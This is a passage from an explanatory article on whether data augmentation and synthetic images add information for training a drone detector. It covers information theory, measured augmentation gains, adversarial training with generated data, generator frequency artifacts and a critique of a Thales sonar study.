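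The more serious security problem is that the airport would have refused to use most of $D'$ directly. NCSC warns that the risk of contamination rises when developers use models whose creation method is not transparent, and few organisations could list their image generator's training data.

### What a verifier adds by rejecting pictures

A person can also add information by choosing among the generated pictures. Suppose the airport's photographs are too blurred to show where a drone's rotors are, so the generator sometimes draws them above the arms and sometimes below. A technician who has handled the drone rejects every picture with the rotors in the wrong place. The remaining pictures all came from the generator, but as a set they now show where the rotors are, which the archive did not. Similarly, in the CCTV comparison, the software can draw both faces and a witness can pick the right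 one.

Li and colleagues describe a process that needs both random sampling and an outside signal. The sampling produces a variety of candidates but no information about the task, and the signal selects among them.

Selection can add at most one bit of information per picture, because the technician only decides whether to keep or reject it. If the technician looks at 1,000 pictures and rejects 100, the decisions contain at most about 470 bits. That is far less information than the pixels contain, but it may be enough to determine where the rotors go. A technician who redraws the rotors instead of rejecting the picture could add more.

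A verifier can add information only if it draws on something outside the dataset. If the airport trains a classifier on the same 200 photographs and uses it to reject unconvincing pictures, the classifier's decisions depend only on $D$ and random numbers, so the original inequality still applies. A GAN's discriminator has the same limitation. Such a filter might still remove obviously bad pictures, but it can't correct a mistake that comes from $D$.

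A verifier can also stop being independent over time. Li and colleagues describe a language model trained to judge whether answers met a user's requirements. One version had to infer the requirements itself, and they trained it repeatedly on its own earlier output while the answers it judged stayed the same. It accepted fewer answers in every round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round looked reasonable on its own, and only a fixed outside standard would have exposed the drift.

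An attacker who controls the verifier can shape the dataset without adding a picture to it. For example, a dishonest reviewer could reject every generated picture of a drone at dusk. This could leave the detector weak at that hour, even though every picture in the final set would pass inspection. The NCSC advises developers who can't vet their labellers to split a dataset so that no single labeller sees all of it, and the same precaution would suit reviewers.

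Li and colleagues list automatic proof checkers among the most reliable outside signals and say these checkers contributed to olympiad-level results in mathematics. But a proof checker's rules fit into a short program, and anyone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could work out every verdict in advance. The verdicts would therefore add no information to the rules. If they still help a real learner, whose computing power is limited, then the definition of information is missing something.

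### Learners with limited computing power

Mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which ignores the amount of computation required. A stronger relative of the data processing inequality, due to the statistician David Blackwell, ignores it too. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that, by Blackwell's result, the original evidence is at least as useful as anything derived from it for every possible decision. This assumes that whoever uses the evidence can extract everything it contains. The paper adds that a second report on the same evidence can still be worth having, because the first may have brought out only part of it.

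An ordinary training program shows a network the same 200 photographs many times. The second showing contains no new Shannon information, yet it improves the network, because one small adjustment per photograph doesn't capture everything the network can learn from that photograph.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors the learner is able to use, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The learner's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is that of its best available predictor, and the usable information is the improvement from seeing $X$:

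$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[X](Y)], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so it contains as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a program that reads English cannot use it until someone decrypts it.

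Suppose, for example, that half of a set of drones are hovering level, a quarter are flying left and tilt left, and a quarter are flying right and tilt right. A sensor records the tilt as 0, −1 or +1. The learner has to predict whether a drone is moving, but the probability it predicts can only rise steadily or fall steadily as the number increases. Since moving drones are at both ends of the scale, its best prediction is 50% regardless of tilt, so the usable information is zero. Squaring the number turns both −1 and +1 into 1, and the learner can then predict correctly every time. Squaring therefore raises the usable information from zero to one bit without any new data.

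No processing could yield more than one bit here, because the raw tilt contains only one bit of Shannon information about whether the drone is moving. In general, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid t(X)) \ge H(Y \mid X)$ for any transformation $t$ that uses only $X$. Processing can help a limited learner approach, but not exceed, what an ideal learner could do with the raw data.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that usable information limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time needed to find it. It also measures only how unpredictable the data remains, and they wanted to measure how much a learner takes away from it. Their alternative considers every program $P$ that can model the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and chooses the one that gives the shortest total description:

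$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of further bits needed to record the data once the program is known. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the selected program the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that a learner with that much time can find, while the second term measures what looks like noise to that learner. The area between the curve of a network's error during training and the curve's final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. This area is small for data the network learns immediately and for data it can't learn at all.

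Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result. With rule 15 the models learned the pattern almost immediately. With rule 30 they made no progress, and with rule 54 they kept improving as training continued. Each rule can be written in eight bits, so by Shannon's measure all three sets of results contain almost no information beyond what was in the random starting rows. But for a learner with limited computing power, the same amount of processing produced a trivial pattern with rule 15, noise with rule 30 and a rich structure with rule 54.

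Another of their experiments is closer to augmentation because it only rearranged existing data. They trained one model on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder than the reverse, and the second arrangement had higher epiplexity. The model trained on it was about as good as the other at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

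Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee useful data, because the measure doesn't account for what the structure is about. Learnable structure can include the regularities of a game engine or an attacker's triggers. This matters because researchers have begun to optimise for epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains a generator to produce high-epiplexity data for a second model to learn from. That objective doesn't favour facts about drones over elaborate patterns that exist only in the generated pictures.

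### The version of the NCSC's claim that survives

The following form of the claim is a theorem. If a developer makes new examples using only the original dataset and random numbers unrelated to the world, then the dataset and the new examples together contain no more Shannon information about the world than the dataset alone. The choice of transformations and of which results to keep must also depend only on the dataset and those random numbers. The same limit applies to a GAN or diffusion model trained from scratch on the same dataset. The NCSC lists the limit only for augmentation and warns about GANs separately, which could give the impression that the limit doesn't apply to them.

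An augmented dataset can still train a better detector. The transformations may express something the developer knows that the photographs don't show. Even when they add no information, they may put the existing information into a form that a real network can learn from.

Flipping and darkening the airport's 200 snowless photographs cannot show how drones look in a snowstorm. A developer who paints white flecks over them adds their own belief about how snow looks, and a pretrained generator adds what it learned from web pictures. A reviewer who has worked through a winter at the airport can use that experience to reject unconvincing results. Each of these sources can supply information the archive lacks, so the airport has to vet each one as it would vet a supplier of photographs.

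## What augmentation and generated data gain in practice

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) measures the benefit of augmentation as the number of extra real images that would improve a model by the same amount.

### How many real pictures a flip replaces

The experiment used CINIC-10, about 200,000 small pictures in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues trained networks without augmentation on sets of 1,000 to 192,000 pictures, and fitted a curve $f_{ref}(n)$ to the accuracy they reached with $n$ pictures. Training with an augmentation gave a second curve, $f_{aug}(n)$. The augmentation is then worth

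$$v(n) = f_{ref}^{-1}(f_{aug}(n)) - n$$

extra pictures, where $f_{ref}^{-1}$ converts an accuracy back into the number of unaugmented pictures that would reach it. Dividing that number by $n$ gives an exchange rate. With 48,000 pictures, random horizontal flips had a rate of 1.88, so the network did about as well as one trained on 90,000 pictures without flips.

| Augmentation of 48,000 pictures | One fixed version of each picture | A new random version each time |
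|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| Crops | 0.98 | 2.59 |
| Horizontal flips and crops | 0.99 | 3.79 |
| Vertical flips | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| Colour changes | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Replacing each picture with one altered version never helped. The gain came from showing the network many versions of each picture, and eight fixed versions gave nearly all of it (3.72 for flips and crops). Blur made the data less useful, probably because the test pictures were sharp.

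The number of extra pictures an augmentation is worth changes with the size of the dataset. TrivialAug, which applies a transformation picked at random from a list of 14, was worth about 100,000 extra pictures at its peak, when combined with flips and crops on a set of 50,000. Its value fell quickly as the dataset grew, because many of its pictures look unlike real ones and such pictures are less useful when the dataset is large. Horizontal flips gave a smaller benefit that continued at much larger sizes, up to about 350,000 pictures according to the fitted curve, although the largest set in the experiment was well below that size.

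The airport can't apply an exchange rate of 3.79 to its 200 photographs, since the smallest set used for these curves had 1,000 pictures. The rates also compare augmented pictures with unaugmented real ones. The airport would augment any new photographs too, so a high exchange rate is not a reason to stop taking them.

### Why unrealistic pictures can still help

Augmented pictures can be useful even if they look unrealistic. When Geiping and colleagues added upside-down copies to a set of 48,000 pictures, the combined set was worth 1.30 times the original. The upside-down copies alone were worth only 5% of the original.

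An experiment by Geiping and colleagues implies that random flips do more than teach a network invariance (that a flip doesn't change the label), which is the usual explanation for why augmentation helps. The researchers built networks that always give a picture and its mirror image the same answer. On small and medium datasets, an ordinary network trained with random flips did better than these networks, which caught up only as the dataset grew.

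Another experiment used one picture from each of ten classes, and every training and test picture was a rotation of one of those ten. Rotation can't produce a mirror image or a crop, so flipping and cropping added training pictures that could never appear in the test. Both still improved accuracy, and cropping improved it a great deal.

Geiping and colleagues attribute part of the gain to randomness. A network trained repeatedly on the same pictures starts to memorise them, and its adjustments become small and similar from one batch to the next. New random versions of the pictures keep the adjustments varied. By the end of training, their measure of this variation was 13.2 without augmentation and 24.7 with random flips and crops. The network trained with augmentation also ended in a flatter place, meaning its parameters could move further before its error reached a set level (16.3 compared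 with 11.4). Researchers associate flatness with better results on new pictures, but this correlation doesn't prove that flatness causes the improvement.

### Training on the worst small change

Training on random changes prepares a model poorly for an attacker, who picks the change that does the most damage. In 2022 the NCSC advised developers to consider "security-specific data augmentation" alongside ordinary augmentation, and noted that it is often called adversarial training. This advice appears in the principle on securing the supply chain, which could mislead readers, because adversarial training mainly defends against evasion, not poisoning. Elsewhere in the guidance, the NCSC suggests it for systems whose inputs are uncontrolled and whose failure would be catastrophic, a description that fits a drone detector beside a runway.

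Each round of adversarial training has three steps:

1. The training program takes a batch of labelled pictures.
2. For each picture, it searches for the small change that most increases the detector's error, without moving any colour value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$.
3. It adjusts the detector to give the altered pictures their original labels.

If $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters, the aim is

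$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

A common limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to about 3% of its range. The worst change depends on the detector's current parameters, so the program has to repeat the search throughout training instead of preparing the pictures in advance, as it can with flips.

This kind of training needs more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case in which a picture is a list of $d$ numbers. The $i$th number averages $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. For simplicity, let every $\mu_i$ be 1 or −1.

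A learner can average $n$ examples, after reversing the signs of those from the second class, to get a template $w$. It then classifies a new picture $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. For a picture from the first class, this score averages $d$. An attacker who moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction lowers it by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. If the template is mostly noise, this is about

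$$0.8\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so the score stays positive on average only if $n$ is greater than about $(0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma)^2$. In the case that Schmidt and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ grows with $d^{1/4}$, so the number of examples has to grow with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. They also proved that no learning method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

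A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so $d = 3{,}072$. With $\sigma = 3.7$, a template made from one example misclassifies about one in 10,000 ordinary pictures. An attacker who changes each value by only 0.25 raises the error rate to about one in five by using thousands of small changes to exploit the noise in the template. Averaging ten examples removes most of the noise and brings the error rate under attack back to almost zero.

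Real networks show a similar gap. A network that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified nearly all the training pictures correctly even under attack. On new pictures, it was right 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to make a standard network robust. The gap was much smaller for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. More data isn't guaranteed to help, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) recounts a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

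### How generated pictures raised robustness

If CIFAR-10 is too small, a developer might try enlarging it with images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10. Several groups did this and measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary augmentation, which had mostly failed in earlier attempts, worked when the network's parameters were also averaged over the course of training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reached a higher score by adding a million generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) then used 100 million, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues,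 2023) switched to a newer diffusion model.

| Source | Additions to the original 50,000 pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | None | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | Ordinary augmentation | 60.07% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 1 million generated pictures | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated pictures | 66.10% |
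| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated pictures | 70.69% |

These models differ in more than their data, so the table can't show how much of the rise came from the generated pictures. Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, with a smaller network and the same number of training steps each time:

| Generated pictures | Accuracy without an attack | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end of training |
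|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million generated images added 9 points of robust accuracy, and the next 49 million added about one. Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy fell 9 points between its peak and the end of training, a problem known as robust overfitting, but this drop disappeared with 500,000 or more generated images.

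The quality of the generated pictures mattered as well as the quantity. When Wang and colleagues ran the diffusion model for only 5 steps per picture instead of 20, the pictures were much less like real ones and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. Training with these poorer pictures was still better than training with no generated pictures.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has evaluated more than 120 models with AutoAttack. In 2023, the 70.69% model beat every entry for this attack, including the best one trained with real pictures from outside CIFAR-10, which scored 66.58%. Generated data was still in use in 2026, when *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* raised the score of a smaller network from 67.31%, which Wang and colleagues had reached in 2023, to 67.86% by also training it on the diffusion model's internal representations of pictures.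 That gain of about half a point is small, and larger networks on the leaderboard score higher.

### Why this does not break the information limit

The generators in these CIFAR-10 experiments learned only from CIFAR-10, so the data processing inequality applies to their pictures. In the simple case that Schmidt and colleagues analyzed, generated pictures could not have beaten the lower bound, because training a generator and then a classifier is still a way of learning from the same examples. The rise from 47% to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 therefore means that earlier methods left much of the information in its 50,000 training pictures unused.

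Part of the gain has little to do with what the pictures show. Gowal and colleagues found that even random noise, drawn from a bell curve and resembling nothing, could improve robustness. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, offer a reason why such data might help. They split errors under attack into two parts, which for a classifier $f$ gives

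$$\Pr[\text{error under attack}] \le \Pr[f(x) \ne y] + \Pr[\text{a small change to } x \text{ alters } f(x)].$$

The last term doesn't contain the label $y$, so a network can learn stability from any image, even one with a doubtful label, by being trained to give the same answer before and after a small change to the image.

Generated data helps more when the generator has learned from images outside the dataset. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated data. Wang and colleagues raised it to 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. An airport with 200 photographs might gain little from a generator trained on those alone, though none of these experiments started with so few images.

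### Generated pictures compared with retrieved ones

A developer who uses a pretrained generator could instead go back to the pictures it learned from. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, compared the two options using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-2B, the public collection of two billion captioned pictures behind it. For each class they wanted to recognise, such as a type of aircraft, they did the following:

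1. They had a language model write captions and Stable Diffusion turn them into pictures.
2. They searched LAION-2B for real pictures with the class name in the caption, or with a similar meaning.
3. They kept the 30% of each set that best matched the class name, according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text.
4. They trained copies of a CLIP model on one set or the other, and tested them on real pictures.

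The generated pictures did best on aircraft. Before the extra training, the model identified 64.9% of aircraft types correctly. Training on 139,000 generated pictures raised this to 68.7%, while training on the same number of retrieved pictures raised it to 82.7%. Matching the results from 15,000 retrieved pictures took 500,000 generated ones, about 33 times as many. On the other four tasks, which included flowers, cars and textures, retrieved pictures also did as well as generated ones or better. Adding generated aircraft pictures to the retrieved ones gave worse results than using the retrieved ones alone.

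All these aircraft scores also depended on real labelled photographs, which Geng and colleagues used to train a final layer on top of each model. Without that layer, the model trained on 500,000 generated pictures scored 28.9%, and the one trained on 15,000 retrieved pictures scored 39.5%.

Many of the generated aircraft had the wrong details. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew a different arrangement. To separate the effect of these errors from that of blur and other visual flaws, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting pictures had the generator's visual flaws but showed the aircraft correctly. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy, but even heavily treated pictures were better for training than fully generated ones, so both the visual flaws and the wrong details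 made the generated pictures worse for training.

An airport that avoids untrusted data may not want to use retrieved pictures either. LAION-2B is a list of links to other people's websites, so it is vulnerable to lapsed domains, like the collections in the NSA's guidance. But Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from the same links, so using its output instead doesn't remove the risk. Retrieved pictures at least have a recorded source, and 15,000 of them are easier to inspect than 500,000 generated ones.

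Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data is private, as it often is, and it works badly when the web has few suitable pictures. Geng and colleagues cite a study of medical images in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real scans. In that study, a classifier trained on the generated pictures beat one trained on medical pictures retrieved from LAION. Generated pictures may also work better than retrieved ones for an airport's own camera.

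### Newer generators and contrary results

Geng and colleagues tested only early versions of Stable Diffusion, so better generators might have been expected to close the gap. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found the opposite when it trained classifiers on pictures from 13 generators:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real pictures | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
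| Real (ImageNet) | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest of these generators produced the most useful training pictures. The high scores in the last column suggest that newer generators produce pictures whose class is too easy to recognise, much as BigGAN-deep did when truncation made its pictures cleaner and less varied. A developer who tested only on generated pictures would have ranked Qwen first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last among these four.

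*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used modern generators to recreate 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, with the goal of keeping the content the same. Neural networks could still easily tell the copies from the originals, even where people found it hard. So newer generators leave a difference in appearance that a detector could use as a shortcut.

Synthetic pictures have also worked better than real ones as training data. *SynGallery* (2026) placed catalogue photographs of paintings in rendered galleries and trained a model to recognise each painting. With 12,403 pictures in each set, training on the renders gave a score of 73.47, and training on the catalogue photographs gave 67.18. Paintings suit this method unusually well because they are flat and a photograph records nearly everything that identifies them. The renderer only has to supply new viewpoints,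 whose geometry is well understood. The method suits drones less well, because a single photograph of a drone doesn't show its back and underside.

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) generated images more selectively than earlier methods and needed far fewer of them. Models trained on its images beat models trained on real ImageNet images by up to 15% on two test sets, one of sketches and one of artworks and other renditions. The generator was presumably trained on many drawings from the web, while the ImageNet training set is mostly photographs. This helps the developer, but the comparison doesn't show whether retrieving drawings from the web would have worked even better.

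### What no transformation can supply

Flips and crops prepare a network only for some kinds of change. Geiping and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of pictures damaged by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Flips and crops together were worth 3.79 times the original data on ordinary pictures but only 0.25 times on damaged ones, where the augmented network did no better than one trained on a quarter of the pictures without augmentation. The 0.25 figure may be unreliable, since versions of the test with two to 32 fixed copies of each picture gave values between 0.63 and 0.78, but every version gave a value below 1.

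Blur, by contrast, reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, but on the damaged ones it helped more than any number of additional clean pictures would have, according to the fitted curve. Some of the damaged pictures were blurred, and clean pictures can't teach a network to cope with blur. To choose a useful augmentation, the developer has to know or guess which conditions to expect.

Some conditions are out of reach even for a developer who knows about them. If all the airport's photographs show drones with four rotors, no combination of flips, crops and noise will produce a drone with fixed wings. A new sensor is equally difficult. Let $c(s)$ be the colour photograph of a scene $s$, and suppose a drone with a hot battery, $s_1$, looks exactly like one with a cold battery, $s_2$. Then for any transformation $T$,

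$$c(s_1) = c(s_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T(c(s_1)) = T(c(s_2)).$$

A thermal camera would show two different pictures, so no transformation of the colour photographs can get both right.

Adversarial training has the same limitation with new attacks. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for two different limits on the attacker, and each score applies only to the limit used in its test. A network that withstands changes of 3% to every colour value has not been trained on a yellow sticker, which changes a few pixels completely and leaves most of the picture alone. The airport could add pictures of stickers to the training set, but it would have to think of the sticker before an attacker used one.

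## Checking a synthetic dataset before use

An airport that has made synthetic images still has to check whether they are fit for training a detector. *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025), a white paper by the defence company Thales and the AI firm Faculty, is a useful example because its dataset combined rendering, a GAN and augmentation. The paper was not peer-reviewed.

### Sonar pictures made in three ways

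The task was to decide whether an acoustic image showed a particular object. Thales doesn't name the object, but its charts label the two classes "cylinder" and "clutter" and it discusses the seabed, so the images are presumably sonar. Thales had 28 real images with the object and 1,268 without. Missing an object would be catastrophic, but a false alarm would only create extra work.

The developers made more images as follows:

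1. They modelled the objects and some of their surroundings in Blender, a 3D rendering program.
2. They used a style transfer GAN to repaint the renders, which gave 1,248 synthetic images of each class.
3. They rotated and reflected the real images of the object and added random noise, until this class was as large as the others.

Thales checked that turning or reflecting the real images gave plausible results. The images already showed objects at many angles and lit from many directions, so these transformations did not create impossible scenes.

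### What two image statistics revealed

GANs that repaint pictures may repeat the same patch of texture, sharpen edges too much, or get the fine detail wrong even when the broad pattern is right. Thales looked for these well-known faults with two statistics.

Any picture can be described as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are edges, fine texture and noise. The spectral centroid is the average frequency, weighted by the strength $A(f)$ of each one:

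$$C = \frac{\sum_f f\,A(f)}{\sum_f A(f)}.$$

Suppose a rendered image of a drone has a strength of 80 at 0.05 cycles per pixel and 20 at 0.4. Its centroid, the average frequency weighted by strength, is 0.12. If a real camera adds noise with a total strength of 50 spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 cycles per pixel, the centroid rises to about 0.16. The synthetic sonar images had a much lower centroid than the real ones in both classes.

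The other statistic came from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of brightness levels occurs at a fixed distance and direction. Thales combined the counts for several distances and directions into a measure of how alike the parts of an image are. The synthetic images were more uniform than the real ones. Repeated texture could explain this, but Thales acknowledges that less noise or a tidier seabed could too.

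A developer could bring both statistics closer to the real values just by adding noise to every synthetic image, without making the echoes and shadows more realistic. Thales also points out that images with different statistics can still train a model well, so these measurements are more useful for identifying possible fixes than for deciding whether to use a dataset.

### Why a GAN leaves marks in the frequencies

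A GAN builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) analyses the two usual ways of doing this. One, transposed convolution, inserts a zero after every value and then smooths the result with a small learned filter. A row of plain grey sky with the values 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which is striped until the filter smooths it.

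The same thing happens to any row of $N$ values $a_j$. If $\hat a_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the original row, then after the zeros go in it is

$$\hat a^{\,up}_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} a_j\, e^{-2\pi i (2j)k/(2N)} = \hat a_k, \qquad \hat a^{\,up}_{k+N} = \hat a^{\,up}_k.$$

The longer row can hold twice as many frequencies, and the second half of them is an exact copy of the first. Every gradual change in the original therefore also appears at full strength as fine detail, which the filter has to remove.

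The other method fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours, which multiplies the component at frequency $k$ by $1+\cos(\pi k/N)$. This factor is 2 for the most gradual changes and 0 for the finest stripes, so averaging removes the stripes but also weakens real fine detail. In experiments, Durall and colleagues found that transposed convolution added too much high-frequency content, while averaging left too little.

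Averaging could therefore explain the low centroid of Thales's images, but Thales doesn't describe how its GAN enlarges images. Renders without sensor noise would also have a lower centroid.

The marks are avoidable. Durall and colleagues added a penalty for incorrect frequencies during training. Even three 3×3-pixel filters in a row were too small to correct the error, but three 5×5-pixel filters greatly reduced it.

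Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, showed that image generators can leave obvious marks. They trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish real faces from faces made by StyleGAN. It was right 75.78% of the time using pixels and 100% of the time using frequencies. On smaller pictures of bedrooms, better smoothing inside the GAN reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on frequencies from 98.24% to 84.20%, but a small neural network still identified every picture correctly.

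### Whether newer generators still leave them

Researchers disagree about whether pictures from diffusion models have the sharp frequency peaks typical of GANs. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) states that these peaks are weak or absent. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, found clear peaks in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. They built a detector that measures only the strength of the frequencies where peaks are likely, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. It caught every picture from Flux 1.1 Pro but less than a third of those from Starry AI.

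File compression may explain part of the disagreement. Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed pictures, and JPEG compression adds its own regular pattern, which can hide the peaks.

Removing the peaks would still leave the pictures distinguishable from real ones. When Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks, most of the neural network detectors they tested worked about as well as before. However, *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) reports that detectors designed around GAN marks do much worse on pictures from diffusion models.

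Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, looked for other features that distinguish diffusion-generated images from real photographs. They partly turned real photographs into noise and had Stable Diffusion rebuild them, producing copies that looked almost identical. They then combined the low frequencies of each original with the high frequencies of its copy, and vice versa. The detectors' classifications mostly depended on which image supplied the low frequencies. The copies also varied less than the originals.

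This part of their work covers only Stable Diffusion, but the traces seem to be widespread. Their best detector without extra fine-tuning was trained on images from a single version of Stable Diffusion and had an average AUROC of 0.988 across ten generators, nine of which were not in its training data. It also worked well on compressed and resized images, so a developer can't rely on ordinary image processing to remove the traces.

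*When Pretty Isn't Useful* links such differences to training. Classifiers given only the shapes in generated pictures came much closer to the results from real data than those given only small patches of texture. The newer generators produced convincing shapes but were worse at fine texture.

### Thales's six training runs

Thales next trained a small neural network on six mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested each version on both kinds of image. Thales used two scores, both based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that it detects.

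A detector gives each image a probability of containing the object, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the detector reports one. PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is 1 if every image with the object gets a higher probability than every image without it. If the probabilities are random, PR AUC is roughly the share of test images that contain the object.

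The F2 score describes performance at a single threshold. With $TP$ objects found, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ objects missed,

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + FP + 4\,FN}.$$

A missed object counts four times as much as a false alarm. A detector that finds 8 out of 10 drones and gives 4 false alarms scores 40/52, or 0.77.

The table shows the number of training images and the score for each run. An asterisk marks real images that Thales had multiplied by augmentation.

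| Run | Real, with object | Real, without | Synthetic, each class | PR AUC, real test | PR AUC, synthetic test | F2, real test | F2, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,206 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 11 | 1,251 | 1,231 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 1,231 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1,251* | 1,251 | 1,231 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
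| 5 | 1,251* | 1,251 | 615 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1,251* | 1,251 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

In runs 2 and 3, Thales compensated for the shortage by giving each of the 11 real images that contained the object more than 100 times the weight of a synthetic image.

Thales wants the real and synthetic scores to be close, which would suggest that the network treats the two kinds of image alike. The PR AUC scores were close only in run 6, which used no synthetic training data. Thales concluded that the synthetic images were not a good match for the real ones.

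It also looked at the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before its final decision. A program called UMAP plotted each list as a point on a flat map. For run 4, the training images formed four groups, because the network had separated real images from synthetic ones and images with the object from those without. On new images, it still separated the two synthetic classes but mixed up the two real ones. Thales attributes this to the synthetic classes being too easy to tell apart, which led the network to learn a boundary that doesn't work on real images.

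### What the scores can support

Thales doesn't state how many images its tests used, but run 2 trained on 11 of the 28 real images with the object and 1,251 of the 1,268 without it. That left 17 of each for choosing the threshold and testing the result, so the real test set was tiny and probably had equal numbers of both classes.

On an evenly split test, random guessing gives a PR AUC of about 0.5, and a detector that reports the object in every image gets an F2 score of 5/6, or about 0.83. Thales doesn't mention either baseline, and they change how several of the results look.

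The network trained only on real images had a PR AUC of 0.52 on real images and 0.55 on synthetic ones, so it had learned almost nothing useful about either. A small gap between the two scores is a good sign only when both scores are good, and these were close because both were near chance.

This also weakens Thales's explanation for the poor results on real images. A misleading boundary learned from synthetic images can't explain why a network trained without them also failed. The augmented images probably came from the same 11 originals, with about 114 versions of each. That may have been too few originals to learn from, regardless of what else was in the training set.

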